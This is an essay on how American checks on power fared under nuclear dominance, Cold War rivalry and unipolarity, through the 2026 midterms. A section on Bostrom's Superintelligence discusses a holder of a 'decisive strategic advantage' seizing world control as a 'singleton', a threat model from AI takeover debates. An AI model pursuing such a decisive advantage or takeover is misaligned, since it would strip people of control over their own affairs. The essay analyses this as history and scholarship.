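In 1945 much of Europe was in ruins, Britain was close to a financial crisis and the Soviet Union had to rebuild on a huge scale. *Atomic Cowboys* (Battle, 2026) concludes that this left the United States as the undisputed world power. In 1948 the diplomat George Kennan estimated that Americans had about half of the world's wealth and 6.3 per cent of its population. His wealth figure was rough, and the economic historian Angus Maddison later put the American share of world output in 1950 at about 27 per cent, nearly three times the Soviet share.

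Americans responded to victory in 1945 as the British had in 1816, by taking men and money away from the government. No enemy could invade the country, which had never needed a large army to defend its territory. *Strategy for an Atomic Monopoly*, a chapter of *The Evolution of Nuclear Strategy*, says the bomb also let Americans put off hard choices about military policy. The army shrank from over eight million people to under two million in nine months, according to American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy*, while Congress demanded lower spending. When the War Department slowed the discharges in January 1946, thousands of soldiers demonstrated in Manila, Paris and Frankfurt. Defence spending fell from $83 billion in fiscal year 1945 to $9 billion in 1948.

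The United States also had very few bombs: nine in the middle of 1946, thirteen a year later and about fifty in 1948. A team needed roughly two days to assemble one, and only about thirty aircraft could carry them. Soviet armies stayed in Eastern Europe, and American studies concluded that those armies could easily overrun much of Western Europe (Gentile 2000, *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950*). In May 1949 a military committee estimated that atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industry but might make the population more willing to fight. Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, notes that planners then assumed in their emergency war plan that such an attack would not defeat the Soviet Union.

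The United States therefore had decisive dominance in the sense that no rival could defeat it, but it could not dictate to Moscow. Writers on AI use "decisive strategic advantage" for a higher standard, a lead large enough for world domination. The nuclear monopoly probably fell short of that, and it ended when the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949.

Americans feared the Soviet Union for most of this period, much as Romans still feared Carthage after 168 BC. The years 1945 to 1949 therefore show how a dominant but frightened republic behaved, but not what happens when a republic has nobody left to fear.

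### Why Americans did not impose their rule

The American government first tried to put the bomb under international control. In June 1946 its delegate Bernard Baruch proposed that a United Nations agency take charge of uranium and thorium mining and of nuclear technology. No great power would be able to veto the punishment of a state that broke the rules. The plan covered mines and reactors as well as weapons because the same materials can produce electricity or bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) note in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that many proposals of the period started from this dual use.

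Stalin rejected the Baruch Plan. The Soviet Union and its allies would have been a small minority in the United Nations, and the United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were working. Stalin had also ordered an urgent Soviet bomb programme in August 1945. The American offer was real, but it would have preserved the United States' nuclear advantage while Soviet leaders had most to fear from it.

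Other people wanted to use force while the monopoly lasted. The paper *Historical Trends on Preemption* names the philosopher Bertrand Russell and Winston Churchill among those who saw a case for preventive attack. The mathematician John von Neumann also favoured an early attack. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, an online discussion, quotes him as saying that if others proposed to bomb at five o'clock, he would ask why not at one.

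Some military leaders also took the idea seriously. In 1947 a board that had evaluated the atomic tests at Bikini recommended that the United States redefine aggression so that it could strike before an enemy did. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, agreed that the president should consider this. According to Gentile, the chiefs bracketed the relevant paragraphs before sending the report to the White House and wrote that only the president could make such a political decision. Truman did not adopt the policy.

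The loudest public calls for preventive war came in 1950, after the American nuclear monopoly had ended. In August the secretary of the navy, Francis Matthews, said that Americans should be willing to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace". General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, recommended a preventive war in an interview, and the head of the air force dismissed him. Some officials apparently became more willing to attack as the United States lost its lead. According to an H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable on his work, the historian Marc Trachtenberg argues that the impulse towards preventive war was much stronger than many scholars believe.

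Truman wrote in his memoirs that "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace". Gentile distrusts such later explanations, because the war plans of the time were about winning a war and had little to do with deterring one. The best contemporary statement of official reasoning is *NSC 68*, a secret National Security Council policy review of April 1950. *NSC 68* states that the United States was not prepared to threaten the use of its atomic superiority to force the Soviet Union into agreements, and that it aimed to change the world "by means short of war". It also describes as doubtful the idea that an atomic attack alone would make Moscow surrender, and says that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant. Officials had both moral and practical reasons not to start a war, so it is hard to know whether the moral reasons would have been enough.

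### Bostrom's test of restraint

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses this episode to ask whether the holder of a decisive strategic advantage would exploit it. He suggests that the United States may have had such an advantage, or been able to get one, between 1945 and 1949 and for some time afterwards. The country could have used that advantage to form a "singleton", his term for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top.

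Bostrom gives several reasons why human organisations hold back. States rarely risk everything for a small chance of gaining much more. Leaders may follow moral rules even when breaking them would benefit them, and they can't be sure what a seizure of power would lead to. Conspirators also have to fear one another. If sixty people in a group of a hundred can shut out the other forty, then thirty-five of the sixty might later shut out the remaining twenty-five. Finally, conquering the world by nuclear war would have caused almost unthinkable harm.

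He thinks the last reason would matter much less to a country with a bigger lead. A government that could disarm every other state at the press of a button, without killing anyone, would find a first strike far more tempting. On this view, American restraint in the 1940s is weak evidence of how a government would behave if it could conquer others with little effort or bloodshed.

Readers of the book disagreed about whether the United States could have won. In the comments on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an online reading group, one commenter argued that the United States could have bombed Soviet cities and built more bombs before the Soviet Union recovered. Another replied that the Soviet Union had survived the loss of most of its manufacturing in 1941 and 1942, and would probably have overrun the rest of Europe. The 1949 military study supports the second commenter. Grace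 added that a small group within the United States would have struggled to dominate the world, even if the country as a whole could have done so. Such a group would still have needed airmen, factory workers and taxpayers to make and use the bomb.

Restraint reveals little when an attempt at domination would have failed, so American restraint during the nuclear monopoly is weaker evidence than it seems. Two other facts are more persuasive. The United States sent its army home and built only thirteen bombs in two years, which a government that wanted to rule the world would be unlikely to do. By 1950 it had about 300 bombs while the Soviet Union had perhaps five, yet Truman did not attack, even after China entered the Korean War and drove American troops back. By then, however, Soviet forces might have responded by attacking Western Europe.

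### Secrecy and security during the monopoly

Bostrom points out that the scientists who built the bomb worked under the army, which took its orders from a government accountable to the voters. In practice voters had no say, and almost nobody in that chain of authority knew enough to object, because Roosevelt had hidden the project from the public and from nearly all of Congress. Truman learned the project's details only after he became president.

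In the Atomic Energy Act of August 1946, Congress transferred control of the atomic bomb programme from the army to a commission of five civilians, after many of the programme's scientists had lobbied against a larger role for officers. But the act also created a new category of secret called "restricted data", which covered nearly all information about making atomic weapons and their fuel unless the commission released it. An idea could therefore be secret from the moment somebody thought of it, even if that person worked outside the government.

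The monopoly explains much of this secrecy, because it gave Congress something to protect. Rivalry with the Soviet Union also contributed. News of a Soviet spy ring in Canada broke in February 1946, while senators were working on the bill. The rules helped keep even the number of bombs secret from most members of Congress, who had to vote on military budgets without knowing how many there were.

Truman kept the decision to use the bomb away from the generals. After the attack on Nagasaki he ordered that nobody drop another without his approval, and in 1948 he refused to give the armed services custody of the stockpile. *Containing the Atom*, an essay on the non-use of nuclear weapons, treats this as a decisive rejection of military control. But a policy paper of September 1948 left the decision to the president alone, with no role for Congress. Americans avoided the rule by soldiers that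 Lasswell had feared, but they did so by giving one civilian more destructive power than any general had ever held.

The National Security Act of July 1947 put the armed services under a secretary of defence and created the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the National Security Council. Its supporters mainly wanted to fix problems from the Second World War, including the poor coordination before the attack on Pearl Harbor. Congress barred the CIA from police work and internal security. The council's executive secretary still had only a skeletal staff in 1949, according to *NSC-68*, a chapter in *America's Cold Warrior*.

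In March 1947, nine days after asking Congress for aid to help Greece and Turkey resist communism, President Truman ordered loyalty checks on more than two million federal workers. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) searched its files for their names, and loyalty boards could dismiss people without telling them who had accused them. The historian Ellen Schrecker estimates that about 2,700 employees lost their jobs and 12,000 resigned between 1947 and 1956.

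Fear of Soviet spies was reasonable, since some had worked in the government during the war. But domestic politics affected the timing of Truman's response. Republicans won both houses of Congress in November 1946 after accusing Democrats of being soft on communism, and Truman appointed a commission on employee loyalty later that month. The two parties found new grounds for accusing each other in the Soviet threat, whereas Sallust would have expected a common enemy to make them put their quarrels aside.

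### Rearmament and war in Korea

The Soviet bomb led to a much larger American military. In January 1950 Truman decided to pursue a hydrogen bomb and ordered the review that became NSC 68, a National Security Council paper. NSC 68 warned in its conclusions that within four or five years the Soviet Union would be able to launch a devastating surprise atomic attack. It recommended a rapid build-up of American and allied forces.

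They also supported it with a version of the garrison-state argument. The drafters wrote that if Americans withdrew from Europe and Asia, the Soviet Union would dominate most of Eurasia, and many Americans would then want "a regimented system" to pay for their defence. According to The National Interest's *Foreign War Has Not Made America a Garrison State*, opponents of foreign wars had long warned that fighting them would militarise the country, while supporters had warned that staying out would do so.

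Truman hesitated over the cost of the military build-up until North Korea invaded South Korea in June 1950. Defence spending then rose from about $14 billion in fiscal year 1950 to $53 billion in 1953. Because this growth came after the Soviet atomic test and the invasion, rivalry explains it much better than dominance does.

Truman sent American forces to Korea without asking Congress to declare war. He relied on a United Nations Security Council resolution and his powers as commander-in-chief. More than 36,000 Americans died in the war. Congress paid for it and extended the draft, so it could have objected, but most members preferred to let the president take responsibility.

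In December 1950, during the Korean War, Truman proclaimed a national emergency. The fighting stopped in 1953, but the proclamation stayed in force until 1978. India's emergency of 1962 also outlasted its war, but by only about five years. In 1973 a Senate committee found four emergencies still in effect, including one from the banking crisis of 1933. It also counted about 470 laws that gave presidents extra powers during an emergency.

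Congress sometimes went further than the president. In September 1950 it passed the Internal Security Act over Truman's veto. The act allowed the government to detain suspected spies and saboteurs without an ordinary trial during an invasion, insurrection or declared war. No president used this detention power, and Congress repealed it in 1971.

### Steel mills and a popular general

The Korean War also produced one of the clearest limits on presidential power. In April 1952 Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, arguing that troops needed the steel. The owners sued, and in June the Supreme Court ruled six to three that he lacked the authority. Truman returned the mills the same day, and workers then went on strike for more than seven weeks.

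In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that Truman could not seize the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, even though the Korean War was still going on and he and Roosevelt had appointed all nine justices. Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is weakest when he acts against the will of Congress, which had considered and rejected this kind of seizure in 1947. India's Supreme Court gave way to a government claiming emergency powers in 1976, when it ruled that people detained under the emergency could not challenge their detention in court. The American judges had an easier case, because they were protecting rich companies from a president whose party was divided, and nobody was in prison.

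A year earlier Truman had dismissed General Douglas MacArthur, his commander in Korea, who wanted to extend the war to China and had criticised the government in public. MacArthur was probably more popular than the president, and huge crowds welcomed him home. But his soldiers got their pay and veterans' benefits from the state, as Wellington's had, and no part of the army supported him against the government. The Joint Chiefs of Staff told Congress they agreed with the dismissal.

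Public fear of communists eased well before the Cold War ended. In 1951, during the Korean War, the Supreme Court upheld prison sentences for leaders of the Communist Party. The Senate censured Joseph McCarthy, the most notorious accuser, in 1954, and in 1957 the Court made convictions like those of the party leaders much harder to obtain. The Soviet Union was stronger by then, and it launched the first satellite that October. Checks on government power recovered after the fighting in Korea ended, without the United States regaining its nuclear dominance.

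### How rivalry helped civil rights

In 1945 most Black citizens in the South could not vote, because officials excluded them with poll taxes, literacy tests and threats. Removing those barriers was the largest improvement in American democracy during this period, and competition with the Soviet Union helped bring it about.

The legal historian Mary Dudziak presents the evidence in *Cold War Civil Rights* (2000). Soviet newspapers reported lynchings and segregation to audiences in Asia and Africa, and American embassies sent home worried accounts of the reaction. In December 1952 the Justice Department asked the Supreme Court to rule against segregated schools. Its brief quoted Secretary of State Dean Acheson on the damage discrimination was doing to foreign relations. When the court ruled against school segregation in 1954, the government radio station Voice of America quickly broadcast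 the news abroad. In 1957 President Eisenhower sent troops to protect Black students in Little Rock, Arkansas, and told the public that America's enemies were gloating over the violence.

Because of its rivalry with the Soviet Union, the government also needed Black citizens' cooperation. Congress had let the draft expire in March 1947 but restored it in June 1948, after communists took power in Czechoslovakia. The labour leader A. Philip Randolph threatened to organise a refusal to serve in a segregated army. In July Truman ordered equal treatment in the armed forces, partly because of the draft and partly because he wanted Black votes in the November election.

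Dudziak's evidence explains the federal government's motives better than the movement's success. Black Americans had organised against segregation long before the Cold War, and many had moved to northern states where they could vote. Presidents wanted to improve the country's reputation abroad, and sometimes a speech or a court brief was enough to do that. Local protest forced them to do more. On 7 March 1965, police in Selma, Alabama, beat people marching for the right to vote. Congress passed the Voting Rights Act that August, and the share of eligible Black citizens registered to vote in Mississippi rose from about 7 per cent to about 60 per cent by 1967.

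The same rivalry gave officials a reason to silence critics. In 1950 the State Department took away the passport of the singer Paul Robeson, who had spoken abroad about American racism. The FBI tapped the telephones of Martin Luther King Jr., partly because one of his advisers had communist connections. In 1964 the bureau sent him an anonymous letter that he understood as urging him to kill himself.

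Civil rights advanced through bitter conflict, as the rights of Roman plebeians had, rather than through the harmony Sallust expected. Having a foreign enemy helped, because the American government needed soldiers and was competing for the good opinion of other countries.

### Schlesinger and Friedberg

In *The Imperial Presidency* (1973), the historian Arthur Schlesinger argued that foreign danger had badly weakened the limits on presidents. He wrote that crises, secrecy and deferential legislators had let presidents take the power to start wars from Congress. In 1951 he had defended Truman's decision to fight in Korea without authorization from Congress, and he later regretted doing so. He also argued that the habits presidents learned in foreign policy had spread to domestic politics. Richard Nixon, for example, refused to spend money that Congress had approved, and claimed that national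 security justified wiretaps and burglary.

Vietnam supports Schlesinger's account. In August 1964, after reports of attacks on American ships in the Gulf of Tonkin, Congress authorised President Lyndon Johnson to use force. Only two members of Congress voted against the resolution, although one of the reported attacks almost certainly never happened. Fear of an enemy made legislators less careful in this case, contrary to the expectation that it leads citizens to watch their leaders closely.

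Aaron Friedberg, a political scientist at Princeton, reached a much more hopeful conclusion in *In the Shadow of the Garrison State*. He accepts that war usually strengthens governments, which tax people, draft soldiers, direct industry and discourage dissent. But he argues that Americans' old suspicion of state power kept the Cold War from turning their country into a garrison state. For example, Congress never adopted the universal military training that Truman requested in 1945, and it cut taxes over his veto in 1948. The government bought most of its weapons from private companies, and its reliance on nuclear weapons reduced the number of soldiers it needed.

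A reviewer in the Claremont Review of Books agrees that the country avoided the extremes that both the right and the left had feared. Domin (2002) also finds the argument convincing, but mentions the country's favourable geography and relative lack of a military threat. Geography offers a simpler explanation for part of the result, as it did for Britain. Cox (2001), in his review of *In the Shadow of the Garrison State*, calls the United States an exception to the historical rule, which is a reason not to expect the same of other countries.

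Both accounts can be right, because Friedberg measures how much the government took from society and Schlesinger measures how freely the president could act. The two may be connected, since a president who relies on missiles, volunteers and secret agencies asks less of ordinary people, and they have fewer chances to refuse him. The Vietnam War needed conscripts, and resistance to the draft became one of the strongest pressures on the government. Nixon ended the draft in 1973, which gave young men more freedom but also removed a reason for their families to pay attention to later wars.

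### Exposure and reform in the 1970s

The FBI had been investigating Americans' politics since before the Cold War. From 1956 it ran a secret programme, COINTELPRO, which tried to break up political groups by planting informers, spreading rumours and getting people dismissed from their jobs. It first targeted the Communist Party, and later civil rights leaders, opponents of the Vietnam War and the Ku Klux Klan. Other agencies also broke rules set by Congress. The CIA opened more than 200,000 letters and kept files on protesters, although it was barred from internal security work.

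In August 1945, army officers persuaded telegraph companies to keep handing over copies of international messages, as they had done during the war. The National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, later took over the programme and ran it until 1975. The government thus kept a wartime power after victory, before the rivalry with Moscow was fully under way.

The public learned about most of this through people who acted outside official channels. In 1971 burglars stole files from an FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, and sent them to newspapers. In December 1974 the journalist Seymour Hersh reported on the CIA's domestic spying. The Senate then set up a committee under Frank Church, which questioned officials and published the details in 1975 and 1976. It found that presidents of both parties had used the FBI for political purposes.

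By then Congress was trying to recover its control over war. In November 1973 it passed the War Powers Resolution over Nixon's veto, requiring a president who sends troops into fighting to report to Congress within 48 hours and withdraw them after 60 days, or 90 in some circumstances, unless Congress approves. In 1976 it passed a law that ended the old emergency powers two years later and made future emergencies lapse unless the president renewed them every year. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 required officials to get a warrant from a special court before wiretapping suspected foreign agents inside the United States.

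Relations with Moscow had improved since Nixon's visit in 1972, which fits the garrison-state thesis. But the Soviet Union had about as many long-range missiles as the United States by this time, so Americans' home territory was in more danger than ever. Congress passed the War Powers Resolution two weeks after Nixon's government put nuclear forces on alert during a war in the Middle East. Gibler's theory that threats to home territory centralise power does not predict reform at such a moment.

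Defeat in Vietnam and the Watergate scandal explain the timing better. Nixon's aides had tried to cover up a burglary at the opposition party's offices, and in July 1974 the Supreme Court unanimously ordered him to hand over recordings that proved his involvement in the cover-up. He resigned in August. The Democrats who controlled both houses of Congress had strong reasons to limit a Republican president, and voters had learned that two administrations had lied to them about the war. Athens likewise put new legal limits on its assembly only after its war had gone badly.

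The laws on surveillance worked better than the law on war, because judges had to approve each wiretap in advance. Presidents of both parties doubted that the War Powers Resolution was constitutional, and Congress seldom tried to enforce it. After a 1983 Supreme Court decision, Congress could also end an emergency only by passing a measure that the president could veto, whereas India's lower house can end one with a simple majority.

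In the 1980s, staff of the National Security Council secretly sold weapons to Iran and used some of the money to arm rebels in Nicaragua, although Congress had forbidden such aid. The money did not come from taxpayers, so Congress could not stop the operation by withholding funds. Journalists and investigators exposed it in 1986 and 1987. Courts convicted several officials, but judges overturned some of the convictions, and President George H. W. Bush pardoned six people in 1992.

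In January 1991, less than a year before the Soviet Union dissolved, President George H. W. Bush asked Congress to support a war to drive Iraq out of Kuwait. The Senate agreed by 52 votes to 47, though Bush said he had not needed Congress's permission.

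## The United States as sole superpower, since 1991

The Soviet Union dissolved eleven months after the Senate narrowly approved the war over Kuwait, leaving the United States without a rival of comparable strength. Checks on power held up fairly well for the next decade, although Sallust would have expected them to weaken sooner. Presidents gained a great deal of power after the terrorist attacks of September 2001. The steepest measured decline in American democracy came in 2025, when China was already a serious competitor.

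### How far the dominance reached

At the end of the 1990s the United States spent more on its armed forces than the next half-dozen countries combined, and most of those were its allies. Scholars call a world with only one great power unipolar. The political scientist William Wohlforth argued in 1999 that no leading state in modern history had been so far ahead in economic, military and technological power at once. Russia still had thousands of nuclear warheads, so the United States could not safely attack it. But no other country could stop the United States from bombing Serbia in 1999 or invading Iraq in 2003, although Russia and China opposed both wars.

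The United States reduced its forces after winning the Cold War, as it had in 1945, though less drastically. The number of active-duty troops fell from about 2.1 million in 1989 to about 1.4 million in 2000.

China's rise probably ended American dominance in East Asia during the 2010s, but that dominance has not fully ended elsewhere. At market exchange rates, China's economy was about 6 per cent of the size of America's in 1991 and more than 60 per cent by 2024. Its navy now has more ships than America's, and American planners can't assume they would win a war over Taiwan. In 2017 the American government named China and Russia as rivals in its national security strategy. Still, the United States spent about three times as much as China on defence in 2024, and Wohlforth and Stephen Brooks argued in 2023 that America was the only country able to fight on a large scale far from home.

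### What presidents gained after 2001

Partisan conflict grew in the first decade without a rival, as the fear-of-enemy thesis predicts, but Congress watched President Bill Clinton's private conduct more closely than his wars. The House impeached him in December 1998 over false testimony about an affair, and the Senate acquitted him. In April 1999 a measure to authorise the air war against Serbia failed in the House on a 213 to 213 tie. Clinton continued the bombing past the 60 days that the War Powers Resolution allows without authorisation from Congress.

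On 11 September 2001 the terrorist group al-Qaeda killed nearly 3,000 people in the United States. Three days later Congress authorised the president to use force against anyone he decided had carried out the attacks, helped with them or sheltered the attackers. One of the 519 members who voted opposed it. The authorisation named no country and had no end date. Presidents of both parties later used it in many countries, even against Islamic State, which was fighting al-Qaeda.

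The Patriot Act of October 2001 gave the government wider powers to search property and collect records. President George W. Bush also secretly let the National Security Agency intercept some Americans' international messages without the warrants that the 1978 surveillance law required. After newspapers exposed this in 2005, Congress legalised much of it and protected telephone companies from lawsuits. In 2013 the contractor Edward Snowden revealed that the agency was collecting Americans' telephone records in bulk, and Congress ended that programme in 2015.

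Bush declared a national emergency after the attacks, and his successors renewed it every year for more than two decades. The 1976 reform required these renewals, but a president only had to sign a notice. Presidents also used emergency laws for purposes unrelated to the attacks. In 2019 Donald Trump declared an emergency to pay for a wall on the Mexican border after Congress had refused him most of the money. Both houses voted to end the emergency, but he vetoed the measure. In 2022 Joe Biden tried to cancel about $400 billion of student debt under a 2003 law meant to help soldiers and other people affected by war or emergencies, but the Supreme Court stopped him.

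These events fit the garrison-state thesis, because power moved to the president when Americans felt in danger, and much of it stayed there. Dominance also mattered, because a president facing a strong rival might not have risked invading Iraq, which had not attacked the United States. The government cut taxes in 2001 and 2003, borrowed the money for its wars and fought them with volunteers. Unlike British taxpayers in 1816, most Americans gave up little for the war in Iraq and had less reason to resist it.

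The courts restored one important protection. In 2008 the Supreme Court ruled five to four that foreign prisoners at Guantánamo Bay, an American naval base in Cuba, could ask a judge to review their detention. But the ruling came more than six years after the first prisoners arrived.

### The attack of 6 January 2021

Trump lost the November 2020 presidential election and falsely claimed that fraud had decided it. Judges rejected dozens of lawsuits, and Republican officials in Georgia and Arizona refused to change the results. On 6 January 2021 a crowd of his supporters broke into the Capitol while Congress was counting the electoral votes. Congress returned that night and finished the count.

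The House impeached Trump a week later. In the Senate, 57 members voted to convict him, ten fewer than the constitution requires. A conviction would have let senators bar him from office. Bright Line Watch, a group that regularly surveys political scientists and the public about American democracy, found that the two parties deeply disagreed about what was wrong with it.

Officials had protected the 2020 election by refusing to help President Trump overturn it, but most Republican senators then voted to acquit him at his second impeachment trial. In 2024 the Supreme Court gave former presidents broad immunity from prosecution for official acts, and voters returned Trump to office that November. On his first day back he granted clemency to about 1,500 people charged over the January 6 attack on the Capitol.

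### Courts, Congress and troops since 2025

Trump's party controlled both houses of Congress in 2025 and rarely opposed him. Trump refused to spend money that Congress had approved, as Nixon had, and dismissed the heads of agencies that Congress had made independent. In June 2025 he bombed nuclear sites in Iran without asking Congress, and the Senate then voted down a resolution to limit further attacks. Michael McFaul, a political scientist and former ambassador under President Obama, also lists purges in the armed forces and the Justice Department, and the indictment of the former FBI director James Comey, in *Democracy in America Bent but Did Not Break*.

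Emergency laws were again important. In March 2025 Trump used the Alien Enemies Act of 1798, which earlier presidents had used only in three declared wars, to deport Venezuelans he accused of belonging to a gang. He also used a 1977 emergency law to impose tariffs on most of the world. The Supreme Court ruled in 2025 that the government had to give the Venezuelans notice and a chance to object, and in February 2026 that the 1977 law did not allow tariffs.

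The courts sometimes ruled for President Trump. Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) found that at least three in four political scientists considered several recent Supreme Court decisions a threat to democracy. These included *Trump v. Slaughter*, which removed the legal protections of independent agency leaders, and *Louisiana v. Callais*, which limited the drawing of districts where racial minorities form a majority.

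Trump also sent soldiers into American cities. In June 2025, after protests against immigration arrests in Los Angeles, he took control of about 4,000 members of the California National Guard against the governor's wishes and sent in 700 marines. He sent Guard troops to Washington in August and later tried to send them to Portland and Chicago. A federal judge ruled that soldiers in Los Angeles had illegally done police work, and in December the Supreme Court refused to let the Chicago deployment go ahead. Trump then announced he was withdrawing troops from Los Angeles, Portland and Chicago.

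Unlike Sulla's soldiers, these troops did not depend on the president for land or plunder, and he obeyed the Supreme Court's order. But the exceptional power he claimed in deploying them had little to do with a foreign enemy. He justified the deployments by pointing to protests, crime and illegal immigration.

### How experts score the decline

Several organisations rate democracies every year. V-Dem, a research project at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, asks experts on each country to judge factors such as court independence and press censorship, and combines their answers into a score between 0 and 1. Freedom House, an American organisation, rates political rights and civil liberties out of 100. The Economist Intelligence Unit (EIU) uses a ten-point scale. The figures below come from Pew Research Center's *Multiple indicators show a decline in the health of America’s democracy*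 (2026).

| Rating of the United States | 2006 | 2015 | 2017 | 2020 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-Dem liberal democracy (0–1) | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Freedom House (0–100) | 93 | 90 | 86 | 83 | 84 | 81 |
| EIU (0–10) | 8.22 | 8.05 | 7.98 | 7.92 | 7.85 | 7.65 |

The fall in the US score in 2025 was about three times as large as any other country's that year, according to V-Dem, and the country's largest since 1789. Only 36 of more than 25,000 yearly scores for all countries show a bigger drop from the year before. V-Dem's measures of how far Congress and the courts limit the president reached their lowest level in over a century. The V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026) nonetheless judged that elections were so far largely unaffected.

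Freedom House's 2026 edition recorded a smaller fall in the American score, from 84 to 81, but that score had been declining for longer. The New Republic's *A Shocking Third Report Gives U.S. Democracy Another Terrible Score* reports that it has dropped 12 points since 2005, compared with an average drop of four in the European Union.

Bright Line Watch asks political scientists to rate American democracy from 0 to 100. The average rating stayed between 60 and 70 in the 23 surveys before 2025, according to its report *The Persistence of Diminished Democracy in a Second Trump Presidency*. The average fell from 67 in November 2024 to 53 in April 2025, then rose to 60 by July 2026, when 568 political scientists answered. In that survey, 55 per cent said the country had free and fair elections with moderate checks on power, while 41 per cent said it had unfair elections and weak checks.

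All these numbers depend heavily on judgement. V-Dem puts the American score for 2025 between 0.51 and 0.62, and its 2025 measures of election quality still describe the 2024 election. Liberty Nation's *Experts say democracy is eroding but their bias is showing*, an opinion article on a partisan site, accuses the political scientists of leaning left. It also cites more serious work by Andrew Little and Anne Meng, who found that experts in these surveys were too pessimistic. Bright Line Watch evidently accepts this, because it now adjusts some of its experts' forecasts for past pessimism.

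Bias probably explains some of the level of these scores better than it explains their sudden fall, because the same kinds of experts gave much higher ratings a year earlier. Bright Line Watch's *Violence, redistricting, and democratic norms in Trump's America* found that ratings from the public also fell by similar amounts among Democrats and Republicans in April 2025, three months after a Republican took office. The direction of the change is therefore more certain than its size, and comparisons with the worst years in other countries' histories are hard to make reliably on such a scale.

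### The elections of November 2026

The midterm elections on 3 November 2026 tested whether voters could still remove the president's allies. In the months before, the administration threatened to prosecute election officials, send agents to polling places and seize voting machines, according to *Voting Experts Feared “Chaos” on Election Day. So Far, It Hasn't Materialized* (Fifield and Elkind, 2026). In July, Trump dismissed the last three members of the federal commission that certifies voting systems, according to *2026 election health check* (Issue One, 2026). He had also encouraged Republican states to redraw their congressional districts, and Democrats in California responded by redrawing that state's districts.

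Judges blocked much of this effort. A federal judge ordered the administration to stop sending election officials lists of supposed noncitizens, and on the eve of the vote the Supreme Court refused to make California set aside thousands of ballots (The Korea Times, *US Election Day arrives after surge in early voting*, 2026).

Election Day was fairly ordinary. The Justice Department sent monitors to every state, and New Mexico officials complained that some had questioned voters around Albuquerque. But NPR's *Tens of millions cast ballots for midterms despite worries of Trump's interference* (2026) found no widespread disruption. Republicans lost both the House and the Senate, and Trump said he was "absolutely willing" to accept the results. Election officials still don't know whether their preparations deterred federal intervention, according to *Election officials prepared for the worst.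 Trump's midterm threats never fully materialized* (Huseman, 2026).

Pew Research Center's *Broad Satisfaction With 2026 Midterm Election Administration* (2026) surveyed 10,247 adults, including 7,692 who said they had voted. Of those voters, 83 per cent thought officials had run the elections well across the country. The figure was 97 per cent among those who voted for Democratic House candidates and 63 per cent among those who voted for Republicans. Only 44 per cent of Republican voters trusted the count of mail ballots.

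In *American democracy was a big winner in the midterms* (Langfitt, 2026), Brendan Nyhan, a co-director of Bright Line Watch, says political scientists had widely expected prominent Republicans to deny the results. That prediction was wrong, but Nyhan thinks the clear margin made denial difficult, so a close election would be a harder test. He also thinks voters were reacting much more to the economy and the war in Iran than to Trump's attacks on democracy.

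As in India in 1977, voters restored a check that legislators had failed to provide. They did not need the president to call an election, because the law fixes the date and the states run the voting. Whether the recovery will last is uncertain. The International Institute for Democracy and Electoral Assistance, an intergovernmental body in Stockholm, found that 90 per cent of democracies that recover from a decline suffer another within five years, according to WQCS's *State of U.S. democracy reaches new low, report finds* (2026).

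### Whether fear of China unites Americans

People have long hoped that a new enemy would unite Americans. Samuel Huntington regretted that the end of the Cold War had removed a source of national unity. In 2012, the political scientists Joseph Bafumi and Joseph Parent predicted that American politics would become less polarised as China grew stronger.

Rehman gives the classical version of this argument. He writes that American officials struggled to set priorities after 1991 and sometimes exaggerated minor dangers because they had no major one. In 2021 he saw signs of improvement in the two parties' agreement about China, including new support for industrial policy and infrastructure. But he warned that hostility to China could encourage violence against Asian Americans, and said no sensible person would seek out enemies for the sake of unity.

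This argument is difficult to test by comparing the Cold War with the years after it, because much else changed. Southern conservatives moved to the Republican Party, incomes became more unequal, party leaders in Congress gained more control over members, and the news media became more partisan. The political scientist Rachel Myrick therefore looked for the effect of threats within shorter periods, in three studies published in 2021.

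Myrick first examined speeches in Congress from 1873 to 2017. She identified 71 security crises set off by 30 countries, then trained computer programs to guess a speaker's party from the words used about each country. The more accurate the guesses, the more the parties differed in how they talked about that country. During crises the parties' language was at most slightly closer, by 0.04 to 0.2 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much scores typically vary), and most of the estimates could easily have arisen by chance. Some crises before 1940 seem to have brought the parties together, but recent ones did not.

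Her second study used 1,457 Gallup polls from 1953 to 2012, with about 1.8 million responses, to measure the gap between the two parties' ratings of the president. The gap narrowed by 0.15 to 0.25 standard deviations during a crisis. By the next poll, usually a week or two later, half of that effect had gone and the rest was no longer statistically significant. Crises that led to violence may have had a longer effect. Polarisation in Congress predicted the gap much better than any crisis did.

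The third study was an experiment with 2,500 American adults in June 2019. One-fifth read nothing. The others read a warning about China's military, spying and cyber attacks, attributed to either nonpartisan experts or the Trump administration. Some versions added that China threatened democracy and human rights. When the warning came from experts, Democrats and Republicans agreed more about the threat. When it came from the Trump administration, the gap between their views was six times as large as in the expert version and twice as large as among people who had read nothing. People rated their own party more warmly than the other, and the warnings reduced that difference by only one to three points out of 100, which was not statistically significant.

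Eddy Yeung and Weifang Xu ran a similar experiment in September 2023, when the Biden administration was also warning about China. They analysed responses from 3,335 Democrats and Republicans. Some read nothing, while others read a warning from Biden's administration, Trump's administration or nonpartisan experts. Yeung and Xu then used five-point scales to ask about military spending, scientific exchange, trade and aid to strategic industries.

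Every version of the warning made both parties more willing to act against China, even when it came from the other party's president. Biden's warning brought the parties closer on restricting scientific exchange, raising Democrats' support by 0.24 points more than Republicans'. Trump's warning may have widened the gap on military spending by 0.20 points, but the result was not statistically significant. Yeung and Xu suggest that their results differ from Myrick's because both parties had come to see China as a threat by 2023. But the warnings did not significantly reduce any of their four measures of hostility between the parties.

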